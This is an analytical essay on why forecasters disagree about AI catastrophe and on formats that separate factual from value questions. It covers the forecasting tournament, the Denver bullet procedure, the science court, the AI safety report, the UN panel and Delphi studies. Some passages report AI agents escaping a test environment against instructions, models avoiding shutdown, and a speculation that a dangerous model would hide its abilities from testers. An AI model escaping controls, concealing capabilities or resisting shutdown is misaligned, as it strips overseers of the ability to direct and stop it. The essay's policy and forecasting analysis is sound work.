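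The *value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another. In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original forecast:

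20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%.

To be consistent, a forecaster who expects future evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it now. One skeptic realized this during the project after guessing that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic decided the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

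To measure the size of a change from a forecast q to a new forecast p, the researchers used a standard formula from information theory:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The value of information is the average of D for the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Because D uses logarithms, it gives more weight to changes in small probabilities than counting percentage points would. The result is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divided it by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In the example, the crux provides about 5% of that value. The most informative question also provided about 5% for the median concerned participant, and nearly 10% for the median skeptic. The skeptic's figure is roughly equivalent to a question with a 20% chance of a "yes", where a "yes" would raise a 1% forecast to 3.37% and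 a "no" would lower it to 0.41%.

Several popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast at all on learning whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, or whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before release. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own forecasts. The median skeptic's forecast would not change if those researchers halved theirs, and one skeptic explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

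Skeptics could not have expected large changes in their own forecasts in any case. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Narrowing the gap by one point

The *value of discrimination* measures how much two people's disagreement is likely to shrink when they learn the answer to a question. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The table gives the forecasts of the middle pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

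| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two probabilities in the first row into a single probability of about 22% and calculated that the gap should shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. They measured the 5% on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Averaging the last two gaps with the same weights gives 21.7 points. By either method, the best question they found narrows the gap by about one point.

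Blake and Yael would move closer only if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried. A "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. At Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes", the expected gap between them is 22.7 points, the same as it is now. At Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks a reassuring result is more likely than Yael does. The expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about the crux itself, and two people who gave a "yes" the same probability would expect almost none.

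Other participants disagreed about whether a "yes" should raise or lower their estimates. One concerned participant would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous model clever enough to do these things would hide them from its testers, so a model that displayed them was probably safe. Five others would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points. The question about safety researchers changing their minds was an even worse shared crux. For the middle pair, it would widen a 30-point gap to about 33, because the researchers would most likely stay worried, the concerned participant would become slightly more worried, and the skeptic would ignore the result.

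Any single question about the years to 2030 therefore explained little of the disagreement. Several answers together might explain more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. Some forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first, their median forecast was that this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting point.

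### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer for the more distant future. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning systems that outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. On the wider set of harms from AI, such as a halving of the population, the groups disagreed mainly about timing.

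| When one of these harms first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The last row implies the totals of 30% and 40%, which are close but would be a poor basis for a joint policy because the groups expected the danger at different times. The concerned group thought humanity would probably have either failed or come through safely by 2100. The skeptics expected most of the danger to come later, which would leave several generations to prepare for it.

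The same difference appears in their answers about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never". Skeptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, and they saw a fair chance that humans would decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. They put the chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed by 2100 at 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

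The concerned group also gave a higher probability than the skeptics to a very good future with AI. Its median forecast was a 38% chance of a future in which powerful AI is in use by 2100 and people in the typical country rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 at the time of the study. The skeptics' median was 13.5%. The concerned participants expected extreme outcomes in both directions, so the label "doomers", which implies that they are gloomy about everything, is misleading.

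### Deep disagreement

The last explanation is that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. A concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, described this as a difference between "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives a probability of extinction of about 6% and the second about 94%.

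In a recorded call, Blake argued that the world is too complex to unfold as theories predict, so a story that ends in extinction is probably wrong. Wesley, a concerned participant, asked why complexity would make survival more likely, since most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms contain no living humans. Skeptics and concerned participants agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But skeptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

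The American philosopher Robert Fogelin called disputes at this level *deep disagreements*. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), he argued that ordinary argument works only when people share a large background of beliefs and preferences, including views on what counts as a good reason. In a deep disagreement, people disagree about parts of that background. They may be unbiased, consistent and well informed and still be unable to settle the dispute by argument, because each reason one of them offers depends on something the other rejects. Fogelin's examples were moral disputes about abortion and affirmative action.

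The forecasters' dispute fits this description only partly. They distrusted each other's ways of reasoning, and each group treated the opinions of people like its own members as better evidence. But nearly all the skeptics said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would make them more worried, so the groups shared some standards of evidence. They also agreed that theoretical arguments and historical comparisons can both mislead, but differed over which to trust more in this case. More years of watching AI could change which one they trust more, whereas Fogelin didn't expect further evidence to settle a dispute about abortion.

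The philosopher Richard Feldman replied to Fogelin in 2005 that people who can't persuade each other can still respond rationally by suspending judgment. For a forecaster, the nearest equivalent is to move toward the other side's forecast. The skeptic who doubled a forecast because other people's were higher did this, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Almost no one else did, and people who think the other side reasons badly have little reason to.

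### How the forecasts have fared

The first results on short-term accuracy come from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the institute. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. The experts were closer, but one question in 38 is weak evidence of which group is right about 2100. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the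 institute hopes that questions resolving in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead also hold distinctive views on long-term risk.

AI has progressed faster than either group expected on some of the 2023 cruxes. One was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving any of several famous open problems in mathematics, including those on David Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof found with AI came in November 2026. The skeptics had put the probability of such a result at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. By the skeptics' own forecasts, though, the proof should barely change their estimate of the risk, since their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. Another crux was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately in 2030 than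 a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. By summer 2026, the best bots had already matched professional forecasters in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus.

The evidence on the best shared crux is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, which showed that AI systems can get past some controls. The median skeptic had thought this unlikely to matter before 2030. But the crux requires testers to conclude that models can do three difficult things, including resisting shutdown, and one escape doesn't establish that. In October 2026, METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

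Nobody has reported how the 22 participants reacted to these events, and their own predictions of how they would react may not be reliable. In 2023, concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts when politicians began to take notice.

### Whether other fields do better

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people don't seem to change their minds much, but do become a little more open.

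No respondent said that the results favored the other side, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed position enough given the evidence. If all the respondents had judged the results impartially, some should have reported losing, unless every project ended in roughly a draw. Draws do seem to have been common. An arbiter of several projects found that both sides had usually been exaggerating, and that each theory held in some conditions and failed in others, much as had happened with Erez and Latham.

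The respondents were otherwise enthusiastic. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought it produced better research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. But they are a favorable sample, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of whether anyone had changed their mind, and "changed their mind" can mean very different things. For example, 15 of the 22 participants in the AI study changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, but the changes were small.

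The forecasters also lacked the method's main advantage, which is that psychologists who disagree can design an experiment, run it and see the result within a year or two. The forecasters could only choose questions about 2030 and predict how the answers would affect their views. And because extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, that question can't end in the usual kind of draw.

### What the study can show about values

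The main question in the 2023 study was designed to be empirical. Comfortable rule by machines didn't count, for example, so participants could not have been arguing about how bad that would be. The two sides' median forecasts were still 0.12% and 20%. Clarifying the question is therefore not enough to produce agreement, even among careful people with weeks to spend on it.

Values may still have played a part. The study's crux questions and its survey of long-term outcomes asked only for forecasts. Even the items about well-being asked how people would rate their lives, not how much those ratings should matter. Nobody had to say how bad extinction would be compared with a lost decade of growth, or what risk would be worth taking for a cure for cancer. The researchers also didn't record who would welcome AI displacing humans and who would dread it, so they could not check whether the two groups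 gave different forecasts.

Values might still have influenced the forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one would like to believe, as one possible reason why so much discussion had little effect. People also have some freedom in which number they report. One skeptic multiplied out the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises and got about a hundredth of the forecast they had entered, then admitted to "hedging up". The skeptic explained that 2100 is far away and that they disliked saying 0%, which aren't moral reasons. But someone who thought it worse to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm could have hedged in the same way without saying so.

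The researchers also chose participants for their opposing forecasts, as Truong and colleagues in effect did when they paired optimists with pessimists. The concerned group might have included someone who expected extinction and didn't much mind it, but the project had no way to detect that person's disagreement with the others. The project also didn't ask the two groups to agree on a policy, which they might have found easier than agreeing on a forecast.

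## Formats that give facts and values to different bodies

The forecasters in the 2023 study only had to predict what would happen, but a government also has to decide what to do. One way to keep the two questions separate is to give them to different people. Experts estimate the effects of each option, and officials or citizens decide how much each effect matters. Americans proposed and tried versions of this in the 1970s, and two international bodies now do something similar for AI.

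Four questions help in judging any such format:

1. Does it keep empirical claims apart from evaluative and prescriptive ones?
2. Does it expose mixed terms such as "safe"?
3. Does it help somebody make a decision?
4. Do the people who lose accept the result?

These criteria can conflict. A panel that published only measurements would do very well on the first but might leave a minister with no idea what to do. The fourth requires only that the losers, even if they still disagree, regard the procedure as fair enough that they don't immediately restart the dispute.

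### How Denver chose its bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said officers needed a bullet that would stop an armed person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow points caused far worse wounds and were the "dumdum" bullets that treaties forbid in war. The draft *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have barred officers from using them. Both sides brought ballistics experts to the city council, so council members had to judge ballistics while the experts told them which policy to adopt.

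More data would not have been enough. A federal study of the period, *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, compared cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people, but no such ranking can tell a council how bad a wound is worth inflicting to protect an officer. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed a different procedure, which they described in *Science* in 1976:

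1. They reduced the dispute to three effects of a bullet that people cared about: stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders.
2. Officials, police and members of the public rated imaginary bullets that differed in these three ways. A statistical analysis of each person's ratings showed how much weight that person gave to each effect.
3. Ballistics experts rated real bullets on the same three effects. Nobody asked them which bullet Denver should buy.
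4. Hammond and Adelman multiplied the experts' ratings by the weights and added up the results.

Let E be a bullet's stopping effectiveness, I the severity of injury and T the threat to bystanders, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Since injury and danger to bystanders are bad, they count in reverse. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, a bullet's score is

S = w₁E + w₂(100 − I) + w₃(100 − T).

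The final calculation gave the three effects equal weight. The ratings in this table are invented, but they show how the formula works.

| Bullet | E | I | T | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed | 30 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 39 |
| The police's choice | 85 | 80 | 20 | 61.7 | 71 |
| A third bullet | 65 | 35 | 20 | 70 | 68 |

The third bullet is better than the old one on every effect, so anyone who accepts the experts' ratings should prefer it, whatever their values. Values matter only in choosing between the third bullet and the one the police wanted, which ranks higher if stopping effectiveness gets more than 2.25 times the weight of injury. A council member who disagreed with the result could tell whether they disputed the ratings or the weights.

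Something similar happened in Denver. According to Hammond and Adelman, the winning bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less injurious than the bullet the police had recommended. The council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it. The procedure therefore did well on all four questions, though the evidence for the last one comes from the two people who ran it. They were also lucky that the facts allowed a compromise. The losing side would have had more to object to if every bullet with greater stopping effectiveness had also caused worse injuries.

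The procedure also dropped the term "dumdum", which mixed fact and value. Instead, the experts had to rate severity of injury by estimating the chance that a man shot in the torso would die within two weeks. That is an empirical question, but choosing it was partly a value judgment, since it ignores wounds that cripple people without killing them. A weighted sum also lets a gain in one effect make up for a loss in another, so someone who thought the police should never use a bullet above a certain severity of injury could not express that with a weight. Someone whose real complaint was that the police shot too many people could not express that either.

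### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, wanted to keep the adversaries and give them a judge. He suggested an institution for scientific judgment in 1967, and a presidential task force that he led worked out the details in 1976. The complaint behind the idea, as Garfield puts it in *Contemplating a Science Court*, was that legislators lack the expertise to weigh technical data and that "scientific facts are too often mangled in the political arena". The court had four main rules:

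1. It would consider only scientific questions. It would make no value judgments and recommend no policy.
2. An advocate for each side, called a case manager, would list the facts that side relied on. The hearing would cover only those the other side disputed, and the case managers would cross-examine each other.
3. The judges would be scientists from outside the field in dispute.
4. They would publish their findings, including what remained uncertain, and leave the decision to officials.

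On paper, the court separates the two kinds of claim more strictly than the Denver process did. But it has no step like the one where Denver's citizens gave weights, so nobody has to say why the disputed facts matter. Two case managers could spend a month arguing over whether a chemical causes cancer in rats when the residents near the factory mainly wanted to know why they should bear any risk at all.

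This is roughly what went wrong in Minnesota. Farmers in the west of the state were fighting a high-voltage power line, and in 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on its health and safety effects. The farmers were worried about those effects, but they also disputed whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land, and they wanted a hearing that covered more than the science. The parties never agreed on terms, and the court never sat. Supporters of science courts elsewhere never got a full-scale trial either, and political interest faded. The idea therefore failed on the fourth question before anyone could test it on the third, because people who expect to lose on the wider issue have little reason to enter a court that can't consider it.

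A verdict also discards information. A judge who declares a statement established or not must decide how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk. Denver's experts avoided this problem by giving ratings. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) later blamed much of the poor use of science in policy on neglect of existing methods for handling uncertainty in scientists' judgments. Their subtitle, "Separating Truth from Justice", shows that Hammond still believed in the division of labor.

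### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the mandate is "to produce an evidence base to inform critical decisions" and that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". They had full discretion over the content and took advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

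People from both the loss-of-control camp and the normal-technology camp helped produce it, which is true of few other documents on AI risk. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of the writers. None of them necessarily endorses all of it.

Bengio and colleagues keep to their mandate fairly well. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Both claims are empirical, and they don't make the value judgment about which mistake would be worse. They write that "risks must be effectively managed" in order to realize AI's potential. A claim that you need B to get A is empirical as long as readers remain free not to want A. But almost everyone wants to realize AI's potential, so readers will take the sentence as advice.

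The International Institute for Sustainable Development has already presented the document's list of measures that could reduce a harm as a list of recommendations. Its summary, titled *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, said that the document "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content.

Values had more influence on the scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped these to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain the change and refer readers to the UN's panel for the wider subject. A critic like Gebru could accept every finding in the new edition and still object that it directs ministers' attention to the wrong harms.

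There is little evidence that anybody used the report to decide something. The announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), promised that the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit that February, which they could do without affecting any decision. Bengio seems to see a gap between the evidence and legislation. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, another of the senior advisers, called for a layer of "policy options" between the two, in which scientists would set out possible courses without choosing one.

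### The UN's scientific panel

The UN assigned factual and evaluative questions to separate bodies. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and asked it for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do.

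The Dialogue is a weak counterpart to Denver's city council. It meets for at most two days a year and produces a summary by its co-chairs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the Panel released its findings on July 1, 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, so delegates had five days to read the findings beforehand.

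In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and promises to document disagreements as well as consensus. It often does so, saying that researchers can't yet tell whether AI's productivity gains in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, and noting that experts dispute whether AI interfered in certain elections.

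The governance chapter is harder to reconcile with the Panel's mandate. There the Panel writes that a "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary codes and technical standards, and that "more sustained processes are needed" for dialogue between companies, states and scientists. The Panel, itself a UN body, also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". "Balanced" is a mixed term too, and the Panel uses it in two ways. In the summary it means weighing evidence without a bias toward optimism or pessimism, which is a standard for scientists. In the governance chapter it describes a mix of policies, and someone who wants no binding AI law could fairly reply that no evidence shows this mix is the right one.

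Panel members can make value judgments when they speak for themselves. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, as saying at the launch that the risks on the present course "are too high", which is a judgment about acceptable risk. Bengio, the other co-chair, made the empirical claim that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

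The Panel's brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents, published that September, is more careful in how it defines loss of control: a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Someone who welcomed that situation could use the same definition. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. But the same release quotes a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The headline of the UN's news story, which Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), included this demand but left out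 the brief's distinction between what is known and what might happen.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the finding itself. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about AI's goals and so neglected ordinary corporate liability. The Panel did call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" in its release, but it didn't name who neglected it. In Bengio's account, the breach resulted from three conditions together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. If all three were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the breach, and nobody can determine which was "the" cause by studying the logs further. People tend to pick the condition they think somebody had a duty to change. Tucker and colleagues pick the environment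 because they hold the company responsible for it. The Panel could have listed the three conditions, named who controlled each, and left the question of blame to courts and legislators.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) complains more broadly that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is always political. That is correct, and it applies to the Safety Report's scope too. But McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, even though its mandate forbids such recommendations. The Panel can't satisfy both McNeil and a government that objects to any recommendation.

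The United States objects to more than that. Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and that the way the Panel was chosen lacked transparency. The first objection is to a claim the UN hasn't made in this case, because the Panel has no authority over anybody. UNRIC's *AI explained* calls the Panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory", although the article's title says the world needs to act now. The second objection affects whether people will accept findings that go against them, and critics with very different politics share it. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) says the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence. The resolution does require members to disclose conflicts of interest, and it allows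 at most two members from any country, which is the number the United States has.

The Panel and the Safety Report are also less independent of each other than they might seem. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more Panel members were senior advisers on the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report for its own version of the evidence dilemma. If both reach the same conclusion, a minister should give their agreement somewhat less weight than agreement between two independent bodies.

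### One condition for scientists and one for the public

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably" and with the public's support. Scientists would judge safety, and the public would decide whether to consent. Each group has a veto, so even overwhelming public enthusiasm would not make up for scientists' doubts, whereas in Denver's formula a high rating on one effect could make up for a low rating on another.

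The first condition is partly evaluative, because "safely" depends on how much risk someone accepts. Suppose 100 scientists all put the chance of losing control at 0.1%. Sixty of them call anything below 1% safe, and the other forty call it safe only below 0.01%. Asked whether development would be safe, they would split 60 to 40, and a journalist would report that scientists are divided even though they agree about the facts. Conversely, if their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 0.9% and they all accepted risks below 1%, they would all call development safe, even though the highest estimate was 900 times the lowest.

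Reversing the order would remove most of the problem. The public, or a legislature acting for it, would first say how large a chance of losing control of AI it would tolerate. Scientists would then say whether the chance was below that limit. This divides the work as Denver did, with the people who bear the risk supplying the weights.

"Controllably" is closer to a plain description, but a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator perfectly would be controllable and, to most people, not at all safe. "Will be done" requires a forecast about companies and governments as well as machines, since a company in a hurry might not build a superintelligence safely even if engineers knew how. Someone also has to decide who counts as a scientist, and the two groups in the 2023 forecasting study were so far apart that choosing between them could settle the answer. The statement doesn't specify what share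 of scientists makes a "broad" consensus, so someone has to decide that too. The condition therefore has an empirical core, but it also depends on several choices that scientists have no special right to make.

The second condition isn't purely evaluative either. Someone who consents because a company has promised a cure for cancer is relying on a forecast, and may withdraw consent if the forecast changes. It is also unclear which country's public has to agree, since a superintelligence built in one country would affect every country.

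The two conditions do make clear that the ban stays until both are met, so a stalemate favors the people who wanted the ban. Those who count every year of delay in lives lost would put the burden of proof on the other side, and they have little reason to accept a procedure that starts from the outcome they oppose. The statement's signatures show that many people like these terms, but not that the people likely to lose under them do.

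### When a conflict of values moves into the science

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, thinks that handing a political dispute to scientists often makes it worse. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues roughly as follows:

1. The world is complicated enough for different sciences to produce sound findings that favor different policies. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".
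2. People who want different things can therefore each find good science that supports them.
3. What politicians call uncertainty is often a mismatch between disciplines, each of which studies a different part of the problem. More research adds facts to every side.
4. So the conflict of values continues as a quarrel about evidence. Politicians put off the decision until the science is settled, and the values go undiscussed.

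The argument holds even if no one cheats. In the case of OpenAI's escaped agents, a security specialist can point to missing precautions, and an alignment researcher can point to agents that knowingly broke their instructions. Both are right, and another year of studying the logs would probably give each of them more evidence to cite.

Research may fail to end such a dispute when people have different thresholds for action. Suppose one person would accept a pause in AI development if the risk were above 1%, and another only if it were above 60%. The best estimate is 20%. If a large study moves it to 10% or 40%, neither person changes sides. Each can still say that the evidence isn't strong enough yet, and anyone who gains from delay will be willing to fund another study. The two disagree about how much risk justifies a pause, which a scientific panel has no mandate to discuss.

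Sarewitz thinks people should argue about values first, in politics, and bring in science once they have agreed on a goal. The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, moved partly towards this view. Its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding how to manage it. By 1996, in *Understanding Risk*, the Council wanted analysis and deliberation to alternate throughout, with the people affected helping to frame the questions from the start. Otherwise experts may answer a question well that the people affected weren't asking, as a science court might have done for Minnesota's farmers. If that is right, it is a mistake to give facts and values to separate bodies at all, because the experts can't know what to measure until they have heard what people value.

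This is a strong objection to the science court and a fair warning to the UN's panel. It is much weaker against Denver's procedure, which began with what people cared about and then asked experts for ratings. The Council's 1996 report was also not a simple reversal of its 1983 report. In 1983 the Council did not ask for separate organizations, and it acknowledged that assessors have to make choices science can't settle, such as how to extrapolate from large doses in animals to small ones in people. The 1996 report changed who takes part and when. People who deliberate together can still ask whether each sentence is a forecast or a preference, and they have more need to because nobody has sorted the sentences for them.

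Sarewitz's own remedy, settling values first, also requires the distinction, because people must know which part of their dispute is about values. In arguments about AI, that part may be smaller than he would expect. Most of the root disagreements about extinction that Truong and colleagues found in podcast interviews were empirical. A parliament could agree unanimously that human survival comes before economic growth and still not know whether a pause would make survival more likely.

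Research can also end a dispute between people whose values still differ. In the example above, a finding that put the risk below 1% or above 60% would bring both people to the same side. If they state their thresholds before the study begins, everyone can see which results would matter and whether the study has a real chance of producing one. If it doesn't, they should bargain instead of waiting for it. Research can also identify an option that most people could accept, as the experts' ratings did in Denver, where people wanted different things from a bullet.

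The layer of policy options that Bengio and Nelson want would closely resemble Denver's table, with a pause, a licensing system and a liability law in place of the bullets. Experts would estimate each policy's effect on the risk, on growth and on who holds power, and legislators would decide how much weight to give each effect. Denver's experts could draw on tests of real ammunition, but nobody has tested a global pause, and the experts who would rate it disagree enormously about the risk it addresses. To represent that disagreement accurately, the table would need separate ratings for each side, and legislators would have to choose between the experts as well as between the policies.

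## Formats that ask each person separate questions

When two people argue with each other, each has their own forecasts and values, so assigning factual questions to experts and value questions to officials doesn't help them. An organizer can instead ask every participant about both their forecasts and their values, one question at a time. The answers show where people differ, provided that their hopes and dislikes don't influence their estimates, but psychologists have found that they often do.

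### The policy Delphi

The Delphi method collects judgments from a group without a meeting. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organizers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and participants can revise their answers in the next round. Early Delphi studies mostly sought a consensus among experts on technical forecasts. In 1969 the American systems analyst Murray Turoff introduced a version for policy questions, which in Turoff's view have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". Turoff's chapter in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975) describes six steps:

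1. The organizers state the issue.
2. They list the options, and participants add others.
3. Participants rate the options, which shows where they disagree.
4. They give their reasons.
5. They rate one another's reasons.
6. They rate the options again.

A policy Delphi is meant to find the strongest case for each option, so that the decision-maker can see them all. It can start with agreement and end with disagreement, which Turoff counted as a useful result. He also noticed that people with strong views take time to engage. In the second round, they assume their opponents have misunderstood the problem and write a few comments to correct them. They start arguing carefully only in the third round, when their opponents still disagree and have reasons.

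Turoff used four scales. Participants rate each option's desirability and feasibility, each supporting argument's importance, and their confidence that the argument is valid. They can answer "no judgment" but can't choose a neutral midpoint. Turoff suggested asking for probabilities only as a follow-up on the more significant options, though some later versions give probability its own scale.

Using separate scales does not by itself separate empirical claims from evaluative ones. By Turoff's definition, a "very desirable" option will have a positive effect and little or no negative effect, which is partly a forecast. Two people could both rate a pause in AI development as undesirable, one because they expect it to fail and the other because they object to what it would achieve. "Definitely feasible" has a similar problem, since it requires that the public accept the option. Turoff wrote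 that when ratings differ, the organizers need to find out whether people are unsure about the consequences or have different interests. They can't determine this from the ratings, so they depend on the reasons people give in the fourth step.

### Two Delphi studies of AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, covering subjects such as health care and manufacturing. Policy has had less attention. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round policy Delphi in mid-2024 with 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists. In the first round, participants rated several statements twice, once for probability and once for desirability.

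| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Over the next ten years AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 81% | 0% |
| By 2030 there will be robust global governance of AI | 28% | 86% |
| The EU's approach to regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies away | 19% | 5% |

Participants clearly didn't just predict what they wanted. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability, and a single question about whether people "support" global governance would have missed it. People can also fail to act because they think an outcome is unlikely, which has nothing to do with their values. For example, a minister who thinks a treaty would be excellent but has no chance may not work on it.

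Many participants praised citizen participation in their comments, but on the importance scale they ranked it last of ten priorities for AI governance. Their praise may still have been sincere, since a person can value citizen participation and consider the other priorities more important.

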